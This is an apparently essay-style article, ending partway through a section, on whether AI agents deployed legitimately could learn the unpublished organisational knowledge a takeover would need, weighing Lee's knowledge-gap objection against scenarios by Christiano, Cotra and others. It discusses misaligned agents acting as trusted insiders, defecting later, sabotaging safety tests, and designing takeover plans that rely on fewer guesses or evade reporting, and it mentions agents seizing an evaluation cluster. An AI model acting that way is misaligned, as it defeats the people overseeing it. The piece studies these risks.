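# AI takeover after legitimate deployment: what AI systems could learn on the job

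## Knowledge gained at work and why it matters to AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control that people can no longer reverse. Whether one could happen depends partly on how capable the systems are and on what they would know about the particular companies, laboratories, governments and armies they would have to outmanoeuvre or run. Much of that knowledge is never published. People learn it by working somewhere for a while, and companies now use AI systems in the same workplaces.

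Suppose a manufacturer has let an AI system run its purchasing for two years. The system knows that one castings supplier will bend its own rules and ship before the paperwork clears if the right person asks. It knows that the finance director has the formal power to approve payments but signs whatever a deputy has already looked at, so the deputy is the one to convince. It also knows that when a shipment is late, the official procedure is to fill in a form, but in practice the floor manager borrows stock from a sister plant and somebody fills in the form afterwards. None of this could have been in the system's training data, because most of it happened after training and nobody wrote it down.

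The manufacturer is imaginary, but the job is plausible. *Flowr* (2026) describes an ordering system for large supermarket chains that chooses between suppliers based on their quality history, delivery reliability and prices, a judgement that used to take purchasing staff considerable effort. A person still reviews the orders it drafts. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI systems learn about suppliers from experience. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace with 831 suppliers, some suppliers overstate their quality or understate their delivery times, and the AI buyer can find out only by ordering from them. To do well, it has to remember how each supplier behaved last time. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) mixes honest suppliers with fraudulent ones and measures learning in two ways, by grouping a system's deals by supplier and product and by comparing the earlier half of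 a run with the later half. A model can improve on one measure but not the other.

Supplier records are the easy part, though. The deputy in finance appears in no supplier database.

### The terms of the argument

The purchasing system is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that uses tools (here, email, ordering software and the payments system) to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines agents in much the same way in its glossary and adds that they may delegate tasks to other agents.

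An agent runs on a model, and the model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that training sets. A developer can run many copies from the same weights, and each running copy is an *instance*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the AI company Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. An instance that has spent two years in purchasing may have the same weights as one that started this morning in a hospital, but only the first has information about the deputy in finance, unless somebody copies its records to the other.

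A system is *misaligned* if its aims conflict with what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is different from incompetence, since a misaligned agent might order the right bolts for two years because doing so serves its real aims. This makes misalignment hard to spot, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They see a significant chance that some AI company will eventually, and unknowingly, hand control of its research to a misaligned agent.

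*Legitimate deployment* means the use of an AI system by people entitled to use it, for work they have openly given it. It excludes stolen weights and copies that have escaped onto someone else's computers. The company issued the purchasing agent its login. If the agent turned out to be misaligned, it would be what security staff call an insider. Pistillo and colleagues use the same word for a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions.

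*Defection* is the point at which a system that has cooperated begins to act openly against the people it works for. Before defecting, a misaligned agent could do damage secretly, for instance by sabotaging a safety test, and its employers might go on trusting it.

*Takeover* is narrower than "loss of control", a phrase that many writers on AI risk prefer and that can cover events that would not be takeovers. Pistillo and colleagues count temporary episodes as loss of control, including ones that people contain at great cost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption could cause the loss by itself.

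In a takeover after legitimate deployment, AI systems that had been working for people eventually turn on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a different danger, in which people gradually lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, without a coordinated grab for power. The dispute over what agents learn at work concerns only the first danger, because gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to defeat people who are trying to stop it.

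### Hayek, Polanyi and Scott on what outsiders don't know

The purchasing agent has gained *situated knowledge*, which is knowledge of a particular place, organisation or group of people, learned mostly by working there. The part about how its own employer runs is its *operational knowledge*. Scholars wrote about situated knowledge long before AI agents existed, and they explained in different ways why it is hard for an outsider to get.

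In the 1930s and early 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board could never have this information, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory bits held by separate people. A committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place".

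One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by using the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route. The shipper only needs to know that a certain ship is leaving a certain port with room in its hold, and this knowledge is worthless once the ship has sailed. *Local knowledge* consists of facts like this about particular circumstances, which are spread among many people and seldom published.

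Hayek argued that statistics can't give a central planner all the knowledge a decision needs, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. He therefore wanted such decisions left to the "man on the spot". He added that other people benefit fully from someone's local knowledge only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to that person, or make them with the person's active cooperation. This condition is a little uncomfortable when applied to an AI agent, because a company that wants the full benefit of what its purchasing agent knows has to let the agent decide, or at least keep consulting it.

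*Tacit knowledge* is skill or judgement that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, begins *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is recognising a face. Most people can pick out an acquaintance at a glance but have almost no idea how. Polanyi's earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), mentions that the British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness could assemble a likeness of a suspect. Even then, the picture served only as one clue among others.

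Polanyi explained why we can't put everything we know into words. We know the details of a face by relying on them while we attend to the whole, and if we attend to the details instead, we lose sight of the whole. Similarly, a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. A teacher's instructions therefore always leave something that the pupil has to learn by trying. Polanyi also cited a laboratory experiment in which two psychologists, Lazarus and McLeary, briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when the experimenters asked which syllables those were, they answered wrongly.

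Polanyi accepted, however, that analysis can reveal some of the details of tacit knowledge, as motion studies do when they break a physical skill into its elementary movements, although he thought such studies were always incomplete. How much analysis can reveal matters a good deal once machines are doing it.

In *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott (1998) uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill in dealing with a changing environment. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. A freighter captain can navigate an ocean, but normally hands the ship to a local pilot when approaching a major port, because the pilot knows its tides, shifting sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic. Scott calls this "local and situated knowledge" and notes that much of it would be useless in a different port. The opposite of *mētis* is *techne*, the Greek word for knowledge in the form of exact rules, which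 a school can teach more or less completely.

Organisations also depend on *mētis*, practical knowledge that their written procedures leave out. Scott's evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt work by following every regulation to the letter and doing only what their job descriptions list. During a long dispute at the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar, workers dropped the quicker practices they had devised on the job and went back to the inefficient procedures that the engineers had specified. Those procedures did not describe how the factory really ran, so an AI system that had read every Caterpillar manual would have learned the slower way of working. Scott also says that war, diplomacy and politics depend heavily on *mētis*, because opponents keep reacting and trying to outwit you. An AI system attempting a takeover would presumably face a lot of this kind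 of opposition.

These three kinds of knowledge are hard to pass on for different reasons. Hayek's shipper could explain everything over the telephone, but someone has to find him before the ship leaves. Polanyi's expert can't fully explain a skill even in person and when eager to help. That skill needn't depend on place, since someone who can ride a bicycle can ride it in any town. Scott's pilot has a skill that takes long practice to acquire and is mostly useful only in the harbour where he learned it.

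The purchasing agent could have some of all three kinds of knowledge. Which supplier has spare stock this week is the kind of fact Hayek described, and the agent can write it down. Sensing that an unusually friendly email from a supplier means trouble is closer to Polanyi's example of recognizing a face. Knowing which procedure to skip when a delivery is late, and whom to call first, is similar to piloting, and it would be worth little at another firm.

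### When the knowledge can travel

Hayek, Polanyi and Scott all wrote about human workers, who take most of their knowledge with them when they leave. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can turn local and tacit knowledge into databases and model weights, which a company can store centrally and copy at almost no cost.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager has some local knowledge, and there is a physical asset, a café for instance, that is useless without it. As long as the knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the business as a whole does better if the managers own the cafés, because ownership strengthens their reason to go on learning about the neighbourhood. That is Hayek's conclusion in formal dress. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, ownership by headquarters does better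 whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction of the two cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value the manager could realise without headquarters. If the managers could realise half of it alone, joint direction would have to multiply the value by more than 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so headquarters can come out ahead below that figure as well.

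This model concerns the ownership of assets and does not involve misaligned AI. It is relevant here because it implies that companies have an ordinary commercial reason to move local knowledge out of people's heads and into systems that can copy it. It is less clear how much of the knowledge will move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite machine-learning systems at the retailer Walmart that use detailed sales records and can overturn a local shopkeeper's advantage in knowing about surplus stock or a customer's favourite ice cream. Those are the kind of facts Hayek described, and they are very different from a pilot's feel for a channel. But the two economists also cite systems that distil experts' working habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, so they clearly expect tacit knowledge to move too.

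### The two questions

Some sceptics think situated knowledge protects people from a takeover. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023) used Hayek's ideas to argue that much important knowledge is in people's heads and private databases, where a rogue AI couldn't get it. The *knowledge-gap objection* is the argument that a misaligned AI would lack situated knowledge, so its early plans against people would fail visibly.

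The purchasing agent is a problem for the knowledge-gap objection because it gained its knowledge through the job its employer gave it, without tricking anyone or breaking into anything. Learning at work might remove the objection completely, or only for the firms and tasks that agents have actually worked on. It might also hardly weaken the objection, if ordinary work doesn't teach the kind of knowledge a takeover requires.

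If it does remove the objection, even in part, should people limit what agents learn about the organisations they work for? The knowledge that would help a misaligned agent after defection is largely what makes an aligned one worth employing, so any limit will also make aligned agents less useful.

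## The case that missing local knowledge would make a takeover fail

The fullest statement of the knowledge-gap objection is still Timothy B. Lee's 2023 article, which he published in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that an AI much cleverer than people could escape from the lab and take over the world. Lee thinks that chess led Bostrom and many others astray. When he wrote, the best chess program had a rating of 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, had one of 2839, which means Carlsen would lose the great majority of their games. Bostrom expected computers to pull away from people in the same way at science and war. Lee's reasons for doubting this come down to five premises:

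1. Most important tasks differ from chess, where both players see the whole board and the rules are simple and fixed.
2. Plans for such tasks need trial and error in the real world, which is slow and usually takes other people's help.
3. Much valuable knowledge sits in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations.
4. Knowledge of one field does not substitute for knowledge of another.
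5. Holders of dangerous knowledge, such as armies and weapons makers, will not share it with a rogue AI.

Lee concludes that there will be many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world. When a friend asked what "special sauce" humans have that machines can't copy, he answered that there isn't any, and that AI may well surpass us at almost all cognitive tasks eventually. So an impressive new model doesn't undermine his argument, as it would a lot of other scepticism about AI.

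### Why more thinking doesn't replace practice

As a student in 2001, Lee helped write a chess program that checkmated his professor. It listed every possible four-move sequence, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best move. A faster computer lets a program like this search further ahead, and because the rules of chess are fixed, the positions it finds could arise on the board. Military planners can't look ahead like that because they start with incomplete and partly wrong information.

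One reader commented under the article that hidden information is no barrier in itself, because the program AlphaStar plays StarCraft, a war game in which each side has to guess what the other is doing, better than almost any human. That seems right, so the contrast with chess can't rest on hidden information alone. According to *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, programs surpassed people at the board game go because they could play against themselves and so had practically unlimited data. A computer can reproduce go exactly because people designed the game, but nobody can reproduce a defence ministry exactly. Whether a planner can practise therefore matters more than whether it can see everything.

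Lee's favourite example of practice is Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in the search for a good light bulb filament. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had made a related argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking power holds progress back. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about the existing papers, because they don't contain the answer. Somebody has to run the experiments, which can't go faster than the processes in the cells.

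Kelly also answers the obvious objection that the experiments could be run in simulation. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and somebody still has to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. This strengthens Lee's case a good deal for organisations. An AI could simulate a manufacturer's finance department a million times, but if it has never heard of the deputy whose approval the director relies on, the deputy will be missing from every run.

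Sarah Constantin has changed her mind on several questions about AI and admits to having seriously underrated the industry. But in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin still does not believe that papers, manuals and diagrams hold enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try.

Part of Lee's 2023 article has held up less well. He suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, much as a physics student who has read 20 textbooks gains little from another 180. AI has since gone well past that level in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that OpenAI's model GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. That contrast still fits Lee's argument about local knowledge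 fairly well. Mathematics is like chess in that a computer can check a proof without any information from outside the data centre, whereas a video editor has to learn what Patel wants.

### Hayek against an AI ruler

Lee takes his third premise from Hayek's argument against central planning. He compares the economy, as the socialists Hayek criticised saw it, to a giant chess board, with clever officials looking down on it and moving resources around like pieces. Lee thinks people who expect a superintelligent AI to rule the world make a similar mistake, because they assume that enough brainpower can solve any problem.

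Hayek's argument fits even a superhuman AI, because a more intelligent planning board would have lacked the same information. The economist Noah Smith, in the newsletter Noahpinion, argues more generally that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, then even an infinitely advanced model can't extract more than the data contain. Companies do hold private knowledge of this kind. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (Marx, Avelino and colleagues, 2026) describes company knowledge as scattered across many software systems, the tacit expertise of staff, and documents written for human readers.

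The analogy has a gap, however, because Hayek argued that a central planner would run an economy badly, and bad planners can still hold on to power. The Soviet government allocated resources in the way Hayek criticised and lasted about seventy years. If an AI had already taken over, its ignorance of shipping and castings might make everyone poorer without making the AI easier to remove. That ignorance would protect people only if it hindered the AI earlier, while it was still trying to gain control and people could still stop it.

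### The prediction of visible failure

Nobody has taken over the world before, so an AI has no successful attempts to imitate. *Limits to Learning* argues that it would therefore have to collect the data it needs "by trying and conspicuously failing". Collecting the data quietly wouldn't avoid this problem, according to the paper, because spying on people unnoticed is itself a skill that has to be learned, presumably with some failures along the way. Intelligence is no substitute for local knowledge. European explorers in the Arctic starved and died in places where Inuit families lived, because the explorers didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothes.

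A small calculation shows why a long plan is so fragile. Suppose a plan depends on 20 guesses about how particular organisations work, that each guess has a 95% chance of being right, and that the guesses are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the plan will probably go wrong somewhere, even though each guess was a good one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any plan whose steps all have to work.

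*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (Reed 2026) gives the most developed recent version of the argument, which Tom Reed describes as basically a Hayekian point. He compares the AI to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks writing plans and collecting strategy threads, but about five minutes into the game his plans no longer bear any relation to what is happening. By the second round, his fleets have been destroyed and his intended allies are invading his home system. He expects that a superintelligence fresh from the data centre would feel much as he does at that point.

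Reed goes further than Lee in one respect. Lee says that other people hold the knowledge and won't hand it over, while Reed says that for many tasks the knowledge doesn't exist until people react to what the AI does. For example, customers show whether a product is good by buying it or not, and no one could have stolen that information beforehand. Reed also argues that most of the text AI companies train on describes tasks without recording how anyone performs them. Programming is the big exception, since the code on the internet is the work itself. He thinks training on text is a poor way to learn most other jobs.

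So the prediction is that an AI that moves against people early will make mistakes, and that people will notice and respond. Each step could fail. People might take a mistake for an ordinary software fault and just restart the program, or they might understand what happened too late. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation before people found out.

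The prediction also applies only to an AI that acts early. An AI that waits until it knows more will make fewer mistakes, and the objection by itself doesn't show that it couldn't wait.

### Bostrom's reply

Lee asked Bostrom about the need for trial and error in an October 2023 interview, which he quoted in his article. They discussed a scenario from *Superintelligence* in which an AI secretly builds tiny factories all over the globe, which then produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at a pre-set time. Lee thought this would take years of experiments and machinery as expensive as that used to make advanced chips. Bostrom accepted that this was a challenge, but said that a smarter designer would see many more possible designs and could choose one "more robust to uncertainty". If one molecular structure works only when various measurements are exactly right, the designer could pick another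 whose parts click into place like Lego bricks, with no need to measure anything afterwards.

Bostrom's planner looks for a plan that depends on fewer guesses. In the calculation above, reducing the number of guesses from 20 to 5 raises the chance that all of them are right from 36% to 77%. A plan that works even if two or three of the guesses are wrong is better still.

Lee was not persuaded. Borrowing Edison's figure, he wrote that a good idea gets you about 1% of the way to an invention. The other 99% would need a lot of human help, he argued, and people won't help unless they understand what they are doing and why. His answer is weaker than it looks, since employees often help with projects whose real purpose they don't know. But it shifts the question from molecules to institutions, and Bostrom's reply most needs testing against the takeover of an institution.

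Some knowledge of one organisation carries over to others, because nearly all of them have payrolls, email accounts and staff who would like more money. A plan built on these features would need few local facts. The same idea came up in a debate about chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties in some systems to grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days. They think it likely that chaos in the brain also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. One commenter replied that a clever planner would choose plans that don't require predicting unpredictable things. Another gave the example of pinball, where an expert player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where it stays under control instead of calculating its whole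 path.

But the reply is weaker for an institution than for a Lego brick, because people can respond when they notice what you are building. They change the passwords, move the meeting, or ring a colleague to ask whether an instruction is genuine. A third commenter on Heninger and Johnson pointed out that defenders who check a system often and correct it quickly can cancel out an intruder's influence even if they are much less intelligent than the intruder. Pinball players also win by reacting quickly, which an AI can't do if it can look in only now and then.

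Robust plans are also easier to notice, at least when they are robust because they repeat the same step. Suppose one of ten officials controls a decision, and the AI doesn't know which, so it approaches all ten. If each official independently has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the AI knew which official to approach, that chance would be 90%.

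Engineers can design for tolerance because they know what is likely to vary. A bridge builder, for example, leaves room for heat and wind. But an outsider planning a takeover can't allow for the deputy in finance without knowing that the deputy exists.

Bostrom's reply is therefore strongest for plans that do damage from a distance and weakest for plans that require people to cooperate. Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages AIs would have in a conflict. A new weapon might work on people the AI knows almost nothing about, while politics depends much more on knowing the particular people. So much of the knowledge-gap objection would not apply to a takeover that relied mainly on weapons, although making the weapons might well raise Edison's problem again.

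### Could an AI learn fast enough on arrival?

Another reply is that an AI does need practice, but perhaps not much. If it can learn a new organisation's habits in an afternoon, it might make so few mistakes that nobody recognises the pattern. Christiano seems to have something like this in mind in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. According to the summary of the conversation, he also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

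Patel agrees with the sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. But he thinks AI researchers can measure learning ability without deploying models in the economy, for instance by timing how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. If AI systems then do the research themselves, he expects them to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

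Reed doubts this possibility. He argues that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell whether one learning method beats another, and that an isolated data centre doesn't have one. He cites a popular programming benchmark as evidence that tests can mislead, because the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept.

This disagreement is unresolved, and it may be the most important one about the objection's second premise. Even on Patel's view, though, a fast learner needs fewer observations, not zero. Hayek's shipper knows about space on a particular ship, and even a fast learner can't find that out without some contact with the port.

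### The AI as an outsider

In his fifth premise, Lee writes that the world's armies and defence contractors know how to make weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI that wants to build a robot army. This is surely true of an AI that is openly rogue. But an army might share the knowledge with an AI it believes is loyal, and would have to if it wanted the AI to do any useful work.

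Lee comes close to saying so in the same article. He expects rocket companies to make, or at least help make, the best AIs for designing rockets, because those companies know the most about rockets, and he expects the same of chip companies. In the future he describes, then, the institutions that hold the knowledge have already brought AIs inside. Marx and colleagues make a similar point about management, that AI systems with a role in a company's decisions need access to what the company knows. In an essay on AI agents, Upadhyaya treats their ability to pick up situated knowledge by working somewhere as the main novelty of the technology, since older software could use only what people had spelled out for it in advance.

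In Lee's picture, therefore, the separation between AIs protects people. The rocket company's AI knows rockets, the chip company's AI knows chips, and neither can take over the world alone. This separation would be a serious protection if it held. But the premise that knowledge of one field can't replace knowledge of another doesn't imply separation, because a single model could have both kinds of knowledge.

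In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel reports that AI companies need at least hundreds of human experts for each new skill, to write example answers and marking schemes for that skill alone. Recruiters advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. This strongly supports Lee's fourth premise, because ability in one field evidently doesn't produce ability in the next. But the results all go into the same model. Lee also expected knowledge to stay with the companies that had it, whereas AI developers have been acquiring a good deal of it by hiring experts by the hour.

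However, these experts sell the general skills of their profession. A lawyer can teach a model to write a securities filing without telling it who at a particular firm reads the filings properly. That knowledge stays in the firm until an agent works there. Whether agents in different firms then pool what they learn depends on how people set them up.

### Lee's position in 2025

Lee returned to the subject twice in 2025, and both times he put less weight on private knowledge. That summer, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he considered the possibility that people would gradually hand more power to AI agents, which would make the AI an insider. His own coding agent asked permission before doing anything risky, but he often didn't understand the requests and got tired of approving them, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He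 still thought companies could manage such agents much as they manage employees, by giving each copy only the files its task requires and having people review important proposals before anyone carries them out.

Lee's 2025 version still relies on private knowledge, but only on what human reviewers haven't told the AI, whereas the 2023 version relied on whatever the army or the rocket company knew. Lee argues that reviewers will always have something to add, partly because they have had private conversations with customers, contractors or policymakers that the AI doesn't know about. He also expects many reviewers to use AI agents of their own to assess the proposals, and those reviewers will tell their agents some of what they know privately. The protection then depends, once again, on keeping each reviewer's agent separate from the one that wrote the proposal.

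In the autumn Lee reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He repeats that battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, and that the bottleneck is often real-world experience. But he now gives more space to other obstacles. He argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and that Franklin Roosevelt had no trouble staying in charge of the Manhattan Project's physicists, though they were cleverer than he was. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, objects that the same book confuses understanding the world with being able to act on it.

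This comparison has the same weakness as the one about armies. The physicists didn't run the government's finances or command its troops. A company that lets an agent do its purchasing gives it control of a budget as well as a chance to learn how the company works, so the agent's disadvantage in resources shrinks as it learns.

The review's other main argument is harder to dismiss. Anyone facing a superhuman chess program can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives an even chance of winning. Lee thinks people could do the same against a rogue AI, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. He expects rival companies to catch up within months, and this has held up so far. Patel cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. However, the second-best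 AI would have to be trustworthy, and in a dispute over a particular company it would also have to know that company. A newly deployed adviser would know less about it than a rogue agent that had worked there for two years.

Lee has wavered on how capable AI might become. He ended the summer article by saying that he didn't really believe in superintelligence, but a few months later he called people who think it too far off to worry about "too complacent". He has kept his conclusion about takeover but changed his argument for it, which used to rest on what the AI doesn't know and now rests on what people can still check, withhold from the AI or use against it.

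Other defenders of the objection have ended up closer to their opponents. Reed holds that AI companies can get the data they lack only by putting their models to work throughout the economy, or by rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. He considers this good news because the process would be slow and visible to everyone. *Limits to Learning* presents the same process as more dangerous. It argues that no single AI could take over the world by surprise, and that the main threat is a group of agents that people allow to run part of the economy on their own, until people can no longer manage without them.

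## The case that ordinary deployment would supply the knowledge

Even some defenders of the knowledge-gap objection accept that AI systems could pick up the missing knowledge by working throughout the economy. Their opponents think this is what will happen, and that no AI will need to spy on anyone or break in anywhere to get it. The argument runs like this:

1. Companies and governments hand work to AI systems because it saves money or gives them an edge over rivals, and they hand over more whenever the results are good.
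2. Doing the work teaches a system what the work requires, including the situated knowledge that nobody has published.
3. A misaligned system can do the work well in the meantime, because good work earns it trust and access.
4. So by the time it defects, it is an insider and has the knowledge that the objection says it would lack.

This reply, unlike Bostrom's, accepts most of what Hayek said. The purchasing agent doesn't have to work out that the deputy in finance exists, because the deputy answers its emails. But the conclusion is fairly narrow, since it concerns only what the system knows. A well-informed insider can still fail to take over, or have no wish to try.

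Writers on AI risk have published several scenarios of this kind since 2019. Most cover how much AI systems control and how hard it would be for people to do without them, so the reader often has to infer that the systems gain situated knowledge by working.

### Automated companies, police and armies

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from how developers train AI, rather than from the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, which the essay rejects. Developers search through a huge number of ways of behaving and keep the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence, so training won't remove it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes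 this outcome more likely. But training changes a system a little at a time, and the system might settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

At first these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They sell services that make money for their owners, and they give policy advice sensible enough that people keep asking for it. Later there are automated corporations and police, and bureaucracies and armies rely more and more on machines. Some systems misbehave early. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. The general defection comes once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Christiano also describes a quieter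 version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and respond, but run into the same problem.

He says little about what the systems learn at work, though he expects training to give them a detailed understanding of the world. His main remark about knowledge is that any effort to suppress influence-seekers depends on the suppressor having some "epistemic advantage", which means understanding more than they do. It is reasonable to guess that an automated police department would presumably learn which complaints people follow up, and that an automated ministry would learn whose signature matters. But the scenario hardly needs these guesses, because the generals lose the army through their dependence on it, whether or not it has learned anything about them.

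Dependence also affects Lee's point that armies won't share what they know with a rogue AI. One commenter on the essay argued that by this stage any army worth having would consist of robots. In that case the AI systems would be the army, so no one would need to share its knowledge with them.

### A million copies of one researcher

Cotra tells a simpler story in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). A company called Magma trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of computer work and rewards it largely on how human graders judge the results. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training can produce a model that does science on its own, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety precautions. Under these assumptions, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She makes the assumptions about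 racing and precautions to find out what would happen if nobody tried harder to prevent a takeover, and doesn't claim that they are true.

Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to the internet. The copies design chips and robots, write software for training AI, and do other work that makes Magma money, such as improving its logistics. Magma keeps training Alex based on how well the copies do, so their experience changes Alex's weights. Alex attempts a takeover when its chances of success are high enough that it expects to gain more by trying than by continuing to work.

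Alex has some situated knowledge even before it leaves the laboratory. Because people grade its work, it learns how they grade, including what they overlook and what they like to hear. Cotra compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking at happy hour will affect their chances of making partner. This kind of knowledge, which law schools don't teach, is close to what Scott meant by *mētis*. But Alex's knowledge is about Magma's staff, and Cotra doesn't say how much the copies would learn about the suppliers, banks and ministries they deal with later.

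In her mainline view, progress is slower than this, and there is no real line between using one model and training the next. She expects that by the time AI can transform the world, the best systems will have inherited many years of training from earlier deployed systems, and most of their further training will be "learning from doing".

That remark supports the reply better than the story of Alex does. If experience passes from one generation of models to the next, a system could know how purchasing departments work because its predecessors worked in them, even if it never had. Cotra doesn't say whether it would also inherit particulars, such as the deputy's name. In her mainline view, models also divide labour more, which is a little closer to Lee's world of separate specialists. She thinks her argument still applies in this more complicated case.

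### How the knowledge gap could reverse

Four years after his essay, Christiano was much more explicit about knowledge. In his workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) says outright that the AI systems are the experts. He describes a world where they design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated litigation, do most trading, run most investment firms and would fight any war. People still work in these fields, but they rely on AI to tell them what is going on and what to do about it. Each system has seen far more data about its own field than any person has.

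Meanwhile, human understanding falls. Today a company that wants to use AI in its warehouses needs people who understand warehouses, if only to set up the system. Christiano expects AI to take over the setup too, and then nobody has to learn how the warehouse works. People who don't understand a system's decisions also tend to let it act, judge it by the results, and train it accordingly. This can work well, but it teaches them very little about why the decisions were good.

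The knowledge gap Lee describes, in which an AI has to get knowledge from people, can therefore reverse. In Christiano's scenario the AI has the knowledge, and people would have to get it back from a system that may be working against them.

Suppose the manufacturer begins to distrust its purchasing agent in the tenth year. The buyers who used to know the castings supplier have retired, and the agent has dealt with the supplier ever since. If the managers switch the agent off, they will be like outsiders who don't know which orders are urgent or which rules everyone bends, and who can't tell whether an odd-looking contract from last month was sabotage or good sense. The managers might now be the ones whose early attempts fail visibly, as they try to buy castings themselves.

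Christiano doesn't think such a world is bad in itself. Most of us already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works, and he says that looking at a data centre is, for him, like looking at a living thing that gets hurt and somehow recovers. The difference is that today somebody understands these systems. Cotra describes the same loss of understanding at Magma, whose researchers would be like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They could see whether profits were rising, but they couldn't judge how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter.

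The reversal makes it harder to catch a misaligned system. If detection depends on understanding more than the system does, and only other AI systems understand enough, then those systems have to do the monitoring. Christiano expects them to do this and much of the policing as well. His optimistic futures also include a time when AI systems acting together could take over, but in those futures people wait for good reason to think the systems wouldn't before letting that time come.

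How far the gap reverses depends partly on people's choices. In reply to an audience objection, Christiano agreed that people would understand AI systems better if there were fewer of them and more human work went into setting up each one. The manufacturer, for example, could keep paying two buyers to visit suppliers. The case for a reversal is also stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. An agent that has handled every order for ten years will know the orders better than anyone, but it may still know the finance director less well than the director's old friends do.

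### The race ending of AI 2027

The scenario that covers situated knowledge most fully is *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare it and wrote two endings, one in which the leading AI company slows down and one in which it races on. They chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, although their median estimates were later.

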